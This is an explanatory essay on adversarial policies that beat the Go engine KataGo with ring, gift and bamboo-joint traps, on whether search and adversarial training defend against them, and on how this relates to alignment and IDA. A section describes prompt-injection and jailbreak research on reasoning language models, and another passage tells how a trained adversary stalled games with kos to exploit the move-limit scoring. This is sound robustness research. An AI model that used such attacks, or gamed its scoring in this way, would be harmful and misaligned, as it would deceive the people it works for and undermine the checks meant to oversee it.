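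In the worst case, the search takes far longer. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree in which the best reward lies at the end of a long chain of moves. At every step the search can leave the chain for a smaller reward, and these rewards shrink along the way, so early results favor leaving at once. UCT eventually finds the best reward, but the number of visits it needs can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the chain, which means each extra move roughly squares the number. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the proof and extends the result to the search used by AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Leela Zero.

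A search that ignored the misleading rewards would do much better on this tree. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) compares these methods with breadth-first search, which examines every position one level at a time. With breadth-first search, each extra move only doubles the work on this tree, but the method is impractical for Go, where a position can have hundreds of legal moves. The worst case also doesn't show how much search KataGo needs, since Coquelin and Munos designed the tree to be difficult. But ring positions resemble the tree in that the value head keeps rating the ring as safe until the capture is very close.

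### KataGo at ten million visits

Wang and colleagues measured how often the original cyclic adversary beat unpatched KataGo at several levels of search. The adversary always used 600 visits. The last column gives the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by adversary | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) | 96–98% |
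| 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) | 58–84% |

More search clearly helped between 4,096 and a million visits, but the intervals for a million and ten million overlap so much that the last tenfold increase may have made no difference. To finish the games in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also had to split the largest searches across up to 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken an engine slightly at a given number of visits.

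Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search when it beat top professionals. Few people who use a Go engine could run this much search as a defence, and the engine would still lose most games to this adversary.

Search helps KataGo much less against this adversary than it does in normal play. Wang and colleagues estimate that raising an early KataGo network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, a fiftyfold increase, adds about 830 Elo points to its strength. Against the adversary, a roughly 2,400-fold increase, from 4,096 to ten million visits, changes the win rate by the equivalent of only about 460 points. Tseng and colleagues propose a similar measure of robustness, which compares how quickly an engine's results improve with search against an adversary and against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search.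 By that measure, their defended engines also fell short against the strongest adversaries.

Against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best when its own search used between 128 and 600 visits. Searching more didn't help and may have hurt it. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that its strategy doesn't depend on looking further ahead. Another possible reason is that its search assumes the victim plays straight from the policy head, so a deeper search relies more on wrong predictions of the victim's moves.

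The adversary would probably win more often if it predicted the victim's moves better. In five of its nine losses to KataGo at a million visits, it reached a winning position and then made a mistake. The recursive version of its search, which also simulates the victim's search, found the right move in all five positions. Two of them needed only ten simulated victim visits, and the hardest needed 100,000. Winning those five games would have raised the adversary's win rate from 82% to 92%.

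### Better judgement or fewer rings?

A lower win rate for the adversary doesn't prove that search helps KataGo understand rings. The adversary models a searching victim less accurately, and a victim that searches far more than those the adversary trained against may behave in unfamiliar ways. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one.

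To separate these effects, they took ten positions from games that KataGo, playing at 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each, a Go expert on the team had identified KataGo's last chance to win. They then gave KataGo more search and recorded whether it ranked a winning move first. It did so in two positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. Since the position was already on the board, KataGo could not have improved by avoiding rings, so search does correct some of the network's misjudgements.

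The adversary can respond by setting its traps earlier. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by the fully trained version against KataGo at ten million visits with 25 wins by the earlier version against KataGo at 1,600 visits. The gap between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring averaged 8.4 moves for the fully trained adversary and 6.4 for the earlier one, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 70. A longer gap means KataGo has to look further ahead to see the danger.

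In the most extreme test, Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It still chose a losing move in all five. The sample is small, and the selection favoured hard positions. But at the speed of the earlier tests, a billion visits would take more than four days per move, so more computing power is unlikely to make search a sufficient defence any time soon.

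### What the network can learn from search

A network that learns by copying a search can learn only what the search finds during training, when search budgets are far smaller than in these tests. KataGo's deep training searches rose to 1,500 visits once volunteers took over the computation. Tseng and colleagues report a further increase to 2,000 in March 2023, but the network under attack had finished training by then. It therefore never learned from a search of much more than 1,500 visits, while the search that still failed to protect it in the tests used ten million, more than 6,000 times as many.

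In the example with four unlikely moves, a search of 1,500 visits would reach the capture about once in every 107 attempts, so the visit counts that the policy head copies would contain almost no trace of it. In all ten of Wang and colleagues' test positions, a search of 1,600 visits had chosen a losing move, so training searches from those positions would mostly have taught the policy head to repeat the mistake.

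The games that train the value head are played mostly with KataGo's quick searches, which used only 250 visits late in the attacked network's training. With so few visits, neither side would likely find the capture.

Repeated training can partly overcome this limit, because the search doesn't have to find the whole line at once. If the search finds the capture from one move away, the value head can learn to recognise that position as lost. In the next round, the search only has to reach that position, so the network can learn to recognise the danger from two moves away, and so on. Shallow searches can produce deep knowledge of Go this way, but only if training keeps reaching the relevant positions, and large rings hardly ever appeared. Adding ring positions to the training games improved KataGo's judgement even though the searches were still small, so the shortage of rings seems to have mattered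 at least as much as the shortage of search.

### Language models that reason for longer

Language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, called reasoning models, also use extra computation to improve on a network's first response. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra computation protects two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from attack. In some tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

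More reasoning generally made the attacks less successful, and in many cases their success rate fell towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks or told them what kind of attack to expect. They also asked forty human testers to try to make o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them which of five levels of reasoning it was using. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

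There were two exceptions. Longer reasoning did little when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find requests that didn't clearly break them. And at a given reasoning setting, attacks usually succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in a typical case. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops in those cases. Ambiguity can't explain KataGo's weakness, since the rules of Go always determine who won.

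The attackers in this study also had much less opportunity to adapt than the cyclic adversary. One automated attacker stopped after 25 attempts, while the cyclic adversary trained on about a million games. KataGo's history is a reason for caution, because a little search completely defeated the pass attack, but a longer effort then produced an attack that still worked against ten million visits. Zaremba and colleagues say that their models are breakable and claim only that more reasoning makes them more robust.

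Later work confirms part of the result. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Over that range, the model QwQ-32B went from correctly ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring 75%. Its success rate at protecting a secret contained in its instructions rose from around 60% to 80%. The prompts stated explicitly what the model should do, and longer reasoning gave it more chance to notice and apply those directions. For plainly harmful requests, where the right response may be less clear, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

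The benefit also depends on who can read the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues judged the intermediate steps instead of the final answer, more reasoning made the models less secure. For one model, the share of cases in which the reasoning showed no trace of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%. Every extra step adds another chance of failure, as with repeated calls to an unreliable agent.

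Results from newer models are mixed. *Safety Paradox* (2026) found that more reasoning protected OpenAI's GPT models but gave inconsistent or even worse protection in several others. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) links long reasoning to models abandoning correct answers, even without an attacker.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its tests on models that handle both images and text, extra computation helped most in those that adversarial training had already made robust. This explanation also fits KataGo, whose search works best in positions that the network already judges fairly well, which do not include those with large rings.

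## Have the defences held against new attacks?

No published defence has made a Go engine safe from the cyclic attack. Some defences stop the original adversary almost completely, but each of them has lost to an adaptive attack, in which an adversary is trained against the defended engine. The original adversary is a fixed attack that the defender can practise against beforehand, whereas a real attacker would use an adaptive one.

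Tseng and colleagues ran most of the tests. They built the transformer to find out whether convolution caused the vulnerability, and they also studied two ways of training an engine on attacks. One, KataGo's own countermeasure, starts some training games from positions that contain rings. The other alternates between training an adversary and training the victim to beat it.

### What would a robust engine be like?

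A single win rate gives little information about an engine's robustness, so Tseng and colleagues propose three measures, which they think could apply to AI agents in general.

An engine is human-robust if it avoids the blunders that a person would avoid. The exact definition involves an imagined observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the engine's decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The engine fails if there are moments when this human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The observer picks the moments because no person could tell in advance when a superhuman engine is about to blunder. The consistency requirement excludes lucky guesses, and the intention requirement excludes habits that help only by accident, such as a beginner's rush to capture stones that are already dead. These captures waste moves, but they sometimes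 remove stones that an adversary would have used later. Beginners lose this protection when they learn that the captures are unnecessary. KataGo's early networks seem to have had a similar habit and lost it in a similar way.

The measure always refers to a stated set of opponents, because any engine would fail against an opponent designed to resign whenever a human took over from the engine. Every defended engine in these experiments fails against opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of compute. An amateur could beat the cyclic attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring, which has few liberties and cannot be defended.

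Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of its games against a victim engine while using no more compute per move than the victim. Researchers can only find upper limits on this figure, one of which requires no experiment. An engine wins half its games against a copy of itself, so an attacker who repeated the victim's whole training run would reach a 50% win rate. An attacker who could copy the weights would reach the same rate with no training compute. Attacks are more interesting the further they fall below 100% of the victim's training compute.

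The third measure, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly an engine's results against an adversary recover as the engine searches more. The defended engines recover reasonably quickly against some adversaries, but not against the strongest.

### Ring positions in KataGo's training

David Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. Go players online kept finding other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and as Wu added those, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

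The old adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. By May 2023, the strongest network won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against it even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the attackers' website. With 32 visits per move, the network won all 50 games.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the old adversary against the May 2023 network. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. That is half its old win rate, but still very high for a program that plays like a novice.

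#### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues' first attack on a later network targeted one from December 2023. To encourage exploration, they started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to attack rings. After about 1,700 more GPU-days of training, it won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, eight times the number at which this network becomes superhuman. It won these games without capturing a ring.

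The attack uses the rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose White has a single stone with an empty point beside it. White plays on that point, making a group of two, and Black captures both stones by playing one. White would normally take that one stone back, but here doing so would restore the exact position from before White added the second stone, so the move is illegal. The adversary prepares the board so that one of its dead groups comes back to life when KataGo can't recapture.

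No one has found a reason why KataGo gives these two stones away. It trained under the rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, giving the stones away would gain it nothing. A human player would connect them and go on winning.

Wu later found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions. The training on rings therefore probably didn't create the flaw, and the adversary had specialised in steering the December 2023 network into those positions. Extra search helps much more against this attack than against the cyclic one.

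Training an adversary to this level took a good deal of supervision, which the GPU-days don't include. Partway through, the adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they hit the move limit, where the program scored whatever was on the board. Tseng and colleagues worried that it was stalling in positions that counted as wins only because play had stopped. Scoring games that hit the limit as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty worse than that for the heaviest normal defeat, after which the stalling stopped.

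#### New rings

The December 2023 network was also vulnerable to rings. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days against a series of newer ones. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the researchers suspect this was because Wu's countermeasure had made many other shapes ineffective.

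In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. This again defended against the attacks he knew about, and it worked faster than the first time. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games against that network at 512 visits.

Another adversary, also trained from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped the run to save compute. The rings in its attack are longer and larger than the original ones. A human expert has since used the same attack by hand against the December 2023 network.

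KataGo had by then trained on rings for 1.4 years. The first five months of that training halved the win rate of the best known attack at 4,096 visits. The tests detected no further improvement over the next year. The best attack on each successive network won 47%, then 65%, then 75% of its games. The researchers didn't spend the same effort attacking each network, so these figures don't show that KataGo was getting worse.

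### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's countermeasure is mild. It uses few ring positions, people have to find them, and Wu did not want to sacrifice KataGo's ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a heavier treatment, called iterated adversarial training. They began with the 2022 KataGo network that the original adversary had beaten, and repeated two steps:

1. Train the victim against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stops rising.
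2. Train the adversary against the new victim, which is now frozen.

In the first step, 18% of the victim's games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. This share was chosen after preliminary experiments in which too few games against the adversary made the victim slow to learn the defence and too many damaged its general play.

| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) |
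|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, or 95% of the total. Christiano had suggested that looking for flaws might take up perhaps half of an overseer's training. The researchers ended the loop of attack and defence because they ran out of compute.

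Within each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating all the earlier ones, probably because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely reached 100%. In the first round, its win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days of training, and another 47 didn't eliminate its few remaining losses to an opponent that plays ordinary Go very badly.

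The defence also depended on search. Each victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against when it used 16 or more visits, but every victim remained easy to beat with one visit, which is close to playing straight from the network. The victims played their training games with 300 visits, so the amplified player learned to cope with an attack that its network still couldn't handle alone.

The ninth adversary, the only one the ninth victim had not met in training, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although the adversary had trained against no more than 512 visits. It still attacked rings. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries had changed the group inside the ring from small to very large and back again, built it around kos, and ended with a tiny diamond. In some of the middle rounds, they marked out their own territory and let the victim invade it and close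 the ring itself. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but the victim had to learn to beat them one at a time.

The treatment also made the engine somewhat weaker in ordinary games. With both sides playing at 4,096 visits, the original KataGo network beat the ninth victim 66% of the time, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Go does not require this trade-off, since perfect play would be both strong and unexploitable. The loss was small next to KataGo's lead over humans, but a developer who ranks engines by ordinary games would have a reason to prefer the undefended one.

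#### Attackers from outside the loop

The ninth adversary had developed alongside its victim for nine rounds, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never seen the earlier victims.

One attack started from the same early version of the original adversary as the gift attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train its victim, and won 13% even when it did no searching. It exploits the bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a gap between them. This is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play on the other. *Iterated adversarial training* describes a sample game in which the first joint appears at move 24 and the joints are part of a large ring by move 102. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens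 to split a joint. The victim makes the usual reply, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and loses the whole ring. It could instead have captured any of several stones that the adversary had left in atari.

The other outside adversary started from the finished version of the original and needed just 211 more GPU-days of training to win 91% of games at 512 visits. It opens by passing several times.

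Both attacks rarely win when the victim searches more. At 4,096 visits, the first won 4% of games and the second 5%. Both had stopped improving in training, and at this level of search the ninth victim was much harder for an outsider to beat than the original KataGo.

### Have attacks become more expensive?

The next table compares the attacks. "New" training is the training the researchers added to an earlier adversary. The last column gives the victim's visits per move in brackets.

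| Victim (its training, GPU-days) | Adversary | Total training (GPU-days) | New training (GPU-days) | Total as share of victim's | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended (21,681) | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2023 (25,888) | Cyclic, retrained | 3,378 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 (33,482) | Gift | 1,865 | about 1,700 | 6% | 91% (512) |
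| KataGo, December 2023 (33,482) | Cyclic, narrow | 4,476 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 (41,511) | Cyclic, large ring | 3,671 | 293 | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Ninth victim (28,296) | Ninth adversary | 7,337 | 1,005 | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Ninth victim (28,296) | Bamboo joints | 1,401 | 1,237 | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Ninth victim (28,296) | Opening passes | 2,434 | 211 | 9% | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) |

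The original attack's share is 10% here rather than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The ninth victim's total includes the compute for the adversaries it trained against.

The table supports the view that defences increase the compute needed for a successful attack. The original adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days. Among known attacks that win at least half their games at that visit count, the least compute used was 3,671 GPU-days against the May 2024 network and 7,337 against the ninth victim, roughly five and ten times as much. No later attack has come close to the original adversary's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* likewise concludes that the December 2023 network is harder to attack but that its defences are incomplete.

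These totals assume that the attacker starts from nothing. An attacker who already has an earlier adversary needs only the new training, which for the May 2024 network amounted to 0.7% of the victim's own. This was less than the year before. Tseng and colleagues think the previous adversary needed so much longer because its series of training opponents was too drawn out and because, by chance, it found a shape that was hard to improve.

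Luck matters so much in this kind of training that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly, but the ninth adversary then beat the victims from all three rounds. The original adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. With more compute, the two outside adversaries might or might not have done the same.

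On the most favourable reading, an outsider with a few thousand GPU-days will probably fail against the ninth victim at high search. But the ninth victim still has the weakness, since one known adversary beats it in two out of five games even at 65,536 visits.

One could also argue that little effort has gone into these defences. The nine rounds of defence used 282 GPU-days, or 1.3% of the compute used for KataGo's original training, and KataGo starts less than 1% of its games from ring positions. Defending against any one known attack takes little compute, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might yet produce a robust engine.

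The size of the collection needed depends on how well training on one kind of ring carries over to others, and the evidence is discouraging. If learning to handle one kind taught an engine about rings in general, its defence should have held by the second or third round. A human beginner needs only a few examples to learn the general idea. The ninth victim had nine rounds of examples, with nearly a fifth of its games against an opponent that did almost nothing but make rings, and it still missed a ring with a small diamond inside.

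Defences for language models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against planted instructions and jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's rules). The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A language model has a much larger range of possible inputs than a Go engine, and its developers can't settle who won by counting points, so one might have expected Go to be easier to defend.

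### Defences that nobody has tried on Go

The compute needed to find attacks limited the nine-round experiment, so one way forward is to find them faster. Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxed or latent adversarial training, in which the adversary alters the victim's internal activations instead of searching for a whole game that produces them. Christiano had earlier proposed giving the adversary much the same help. An altered activation may not correspond to any position that could arise on a board, so an engine might train against attacks that are impossible in a real game. But the method could supply the varied attacks the experiment lacked, using less compute.

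Other methods would replace plain self-play. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a growing population of strategies and repeatedly train a new one to beat a mixture of the old ones. This is close to fictitious play, with trained networks in place of exact best responses. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained in a similar way against a league of opponents, some of which existed only to find its weaknesses. A league for KataGo could include players that are bad at Go in general but good at setting one trap, which ordinary self-play never produces. But each would need training, and the table of the nine rounds shows how much compute that can take.

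DeepNash, another DeepMind program, used a different training method to learn the board game Stratego. The method penalises a player for straying too far from a reference strategy, which stops the two sides from cycling through strategies that counter each other. Once play settles, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. DeepNash thereby approximates a Nash equilibrium in a game whose tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times as large as that of Go. This method addresses cycling, but KataGo's weakness seems to come at least partly from how rarely rings occur and how badly its network generalises from the ones it has seen. An equilibrium method would still have to produce enough rings for the network to learn from, and no experiment shows that it would.

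A defender could also update the engine between games, so that it might lose to a trap once or twice and then avoid it. All the attacks described so far rely on an engine that doesn't learn from its losses, which is why Pelrine could beat the same bot 14 times with the same plan. Updating would work best if attackers had to practise against the live system, where the defender could watch them. It would work less well for KataGo, because anyone can download a copy and practise on it in private without limit. The updates would also have to generalise to the next kind of ring, which the other defences have failed to do.

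KataGo already has a small feature like this. The release history under KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describes an experimental cache, added the previous October. If a user steps forward through a variation until KataGo finds a move it had missed, and then steps back, the search at the earlier position becomes far more likely to find that move too. The developers made this for people analysing games and left it off by default. The cache helps only after someone has guided the search to the missed move, and it doesn't change the network's weights.

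### KataGo since 2024

Every KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024 or earlier. That month, KataGo's developers released the first network in a larger and stronger series, which Tseng and colleagues left out because using it would have required reworking their modified version of the program. The engine has changed much more since then.

According to the update log on KataGo's training site, the project gained two strong networks in March and April 2026 with help from a company called ZhiziGo. On 29 July, KataGo added support for transformers, a new architecture for the engine that its developers call stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models. Self-play began switching to them in late August. By mid-September, the developers reported that training was going well, but suspected that a fault in it was still holding the transformers back. A transformer is now the site's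 top-rated network, and the project has collected more than 106 million training games.

The log doesn't mention rings, and earlier experiments don't settle how the new networks will handle them. The hybrid network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games resisted the original adversary much better than a purely convolutional one, but that test used a fixed adversary. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost to an adaptive attack, but it had a tiny fraction of KataGo's training and no ring positions to learn from. KataGo's published ratings don't settle this either, because they come from games among KataGo's own networks. The developers use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of those networks plays like the adversary.

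Wu doesn't consider the problem solved. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview that doesn't mention the transformers, he says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He credits the hand-made examples for this, but says no one knows how to make a network reliably robust to such positions.

One of his two reasons is that ordinary rules of thumb fail for groups that loop back on themselves to form a ring. For example, to tell whether an eye is real, players look at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is usually false. But in a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can keep the group alive. Human players sometimes get this wrong too, but they usually understand it once someone explains it.

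The other reason is the number of cases. A fight around a ring can vary in the size of the ring, the liberties on each side, which liberties the two sides share, the size of any eyes, the kos, and the number of groups involved. Ten such features with three possibilities each (invented numbers) would give 59,049 combinations. Wu expects that a network trained on many examples will get most combinations right but still misjudge some combination in a large enough ring. This also suggests that the exact shape an adversary settles on means little, because an adversary that has found one working combination gains little by trying others.

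On 21 July 2026, the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo won a widely reported match against KataGo, taking two games out of three with a head start of two handicap stones. He apparently won by playing good Go rather than by using an adversarial attack. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes him as the first human to beat KataGo, but Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten it years earlier after giving it a head start of nine stones.

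Nobody appears to have published an adversary trained against any KataGo network released after May 2024, so the newer networks have not had the kind of public test that every earlier one failed.

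## Is losing to a trick a failure of safety or only of skill?

KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it misjudges a position. Nothing in the published games suggests that it was playing for anything except a win, so a critic can fairly ask what these losses have to do with aligning AI. The Go results show a severe failure of safety if safety means security, but none if it means having the right aims. How much the security failure matters outside Go depends on how much harm a single mistake can do.

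### The case that only skill failed

Christiano's definition of alignment supports the critic. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because she was trying to get what he wanted. More knowledge would make her a better assistant but no more aligned. Christiano preferred this narrow definition partly because he thought other kinds of error were much less urgent and would probably need different techniques. He added that it may make no sense to ask whether a very limited system is aligned, such as one that can't recognise its operator. KataGo can't recognise its operator, so on this view the word barely applies to it.

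In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, Alex Mennen (2018) shows how the distinction between capability and alignment can still apply to Go by describing two programs. The first is aligned but weak, because "trying to win" is the best description of its play, yet moderately skilled opponents beat it. The second is capable but misaligned, and is very good at steering games towards some feature of the board other than its own victory. Mennen suggests building it from a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily, with MCTS searching for ways to reach the highly rated ones. In its handling of rings of stones, KataGo looks like the first program, because it saves the ring when its search finds the danger in time.

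Research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, offers a stricter test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies the term only if the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting and its behaviour fits some other goal instead. If the model lacks that capability, the paper calls the problem a capability generalisation failure. KataGo seems to lack it at normal settings, since it needed far more search than usual to find a winning move in most of the lost positions that Wang and colleagues tested. However, the paper concedes that "capability" is hard to define for a neural network, so someone could still argue that an engine able to save groups of almost every other shape is capable of saving these.

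The effect of extra search also suggests a failure of skill. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner that uses one model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good those results are. Better predictions usually make the planner more competent, but if its judgement is systematically biased, they only help it plan towards the wrong goal. Extra search should therefore help little if an engine has the wrong aims, and might make it worse. But KataGo loses less often to the original adversary when it searches more.

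The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure can do different amounts of damage. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has lost its abilities may do nothing useful. Christiano similarly held that attackers can exploit benign failures, but that these failures don't systematically work against human values.

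A lack of skill might also go away on its own. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI, where several of the attackers work, considered whether current systems offer only a "facsimile of intelligence", with flaws that truly intelligent systems won't have. FAR.AI found this plausible but was deeply unsure. It gave a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society), a 45% chance that someone solves it later, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does.

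### When a wrong belief steers the search

Mennen noticed that the distinction between his two programs is not always clear. If AlphaGo Zero's value head overrates a bad position, the search will favor moves that lead to it, much as the misaligned program would. He expected the search to correct such errors, because it also examines what follows from the position, which shows that the rating was too high. He thought that search improves both the program's aims and its skill, that training a network to copy the search loses some of each, and that the loop works because the gains are larger than the losses.

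From this he drew a less strict condition for IDA than the one in the induction argument. Distillation may damage alignment a little, as long as the next round of amplification corrects any problems this causes.

Rings are this kind of problem, though in a Go engine rather than in IDA, because the next round of training doesn't correct the value head's error. In effect, KataGo plays towards positions from which it would beat a copy of itself.

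This is better described as a wrong belief than a wrong goal, because whenever the search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result instead of the value head's estimate, and with unlimited search it would use only actual results. But if a system searches for whatever its network rates highly, the practical difference between a wrong belief and a wrong goal depends on how often something outside the network corrects the rating, and IDA has no finished games to provide that correction.

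### When a mistake is a failure of safety

A system with good aims can still cause harm. In 2018 and 2019, a flight-control program on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft received false sensor readings and responded as designed, pushing the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. More than 300 people died in the crashes.

How much such mistakes matter depends on the stakes. In a low-stakes situation, where no small number of decisions matters much, good average behaviour is enough. Christiano made this precise in *Low stakes alignment*. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining takes new data into account, and T the total number of decisions. The target is to lose no more, compared with an aligned model, than an amount of the order of

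$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

Suppose one decision can lose at most 1 unit and retraining lags 100 decisions behind. Ignoring constant factors, the system may lose up to 100,000 units over a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the limit falls to 0.01 per decision. But if a single decision can lose everything, ρ is as large as the whole amount at stake, and the bound does not rule out losing all of it.

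A lost game of Go does little harm, and Wu could add ring positions to KataGo's training afterwards. That remedy would have come too late if the first loss had done irreversible harm. Similarly, FAR.AI would call adversarial robustness solved if attackers couldn't in practice cause a catastrophe, even if they could always trick an AI into giving them 10% more resources in a trade.

In IDA, unlike in Go, a failure of skill in one round can become a failure of aims in the next, because every model helps to train its successor. Christiano's list of mistakes that an aligned assistant might make includes building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. A similar failure can occur when one model judges another's work, because training then rewards the other model for exploiting the judge's errors. Christiano admitted that the line between benign and malign failures isn't always crisp.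 His example is a system that predicts what a person prefers and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the system applies all its intelligence to something the person doesn't want.

A more speculative argument also links the two kinds of failure. The LessWrong explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats the attack as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to converge on the same concepts. Its writer had been "utterly certain" that strong engines had a robust grasp of liberties and living groups. One commenter agreed, saying that KataGo had learned a concept that matches liberties almost everywhere in normal play, and that attackers had turned the small difference into a winning strategy that amateurs can use. Another replied that KataGo had very nearly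 learned the right concept and that training for robustness might bring it closer.

A Go engine that has learned a slightly wrong concept of a liberty can lose a game when a rare position exposes the error. A model that had learned a slightly wrong concept of "what my overseer wants" would have the wrong aims on similarly rare inputs. Go can't show whether this happens, because a Go engine has no overseer.

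### How a Go engine differs from IDA

Five differences affect how far the Go results carry over to IDA, and they don't all point the same way.

Go has a true final score. In the comments under Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post, Charlie Steiner observed that somebody wins a game of Go even if both sides play badly, which gives the program a signal that IDA's model doesn't get. Another commenter suggested that IDA is grounded too, since at some point the human must answer without a model's help. Steiner accepted this for the training data but not for the amplification itself, and Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded. This makes the Go results more worrying for IDA, because the blind spot persisted even though Go training has the more reliable check. The score probably also helps explain why KataGo kept playing to win, and IDA would not have one.

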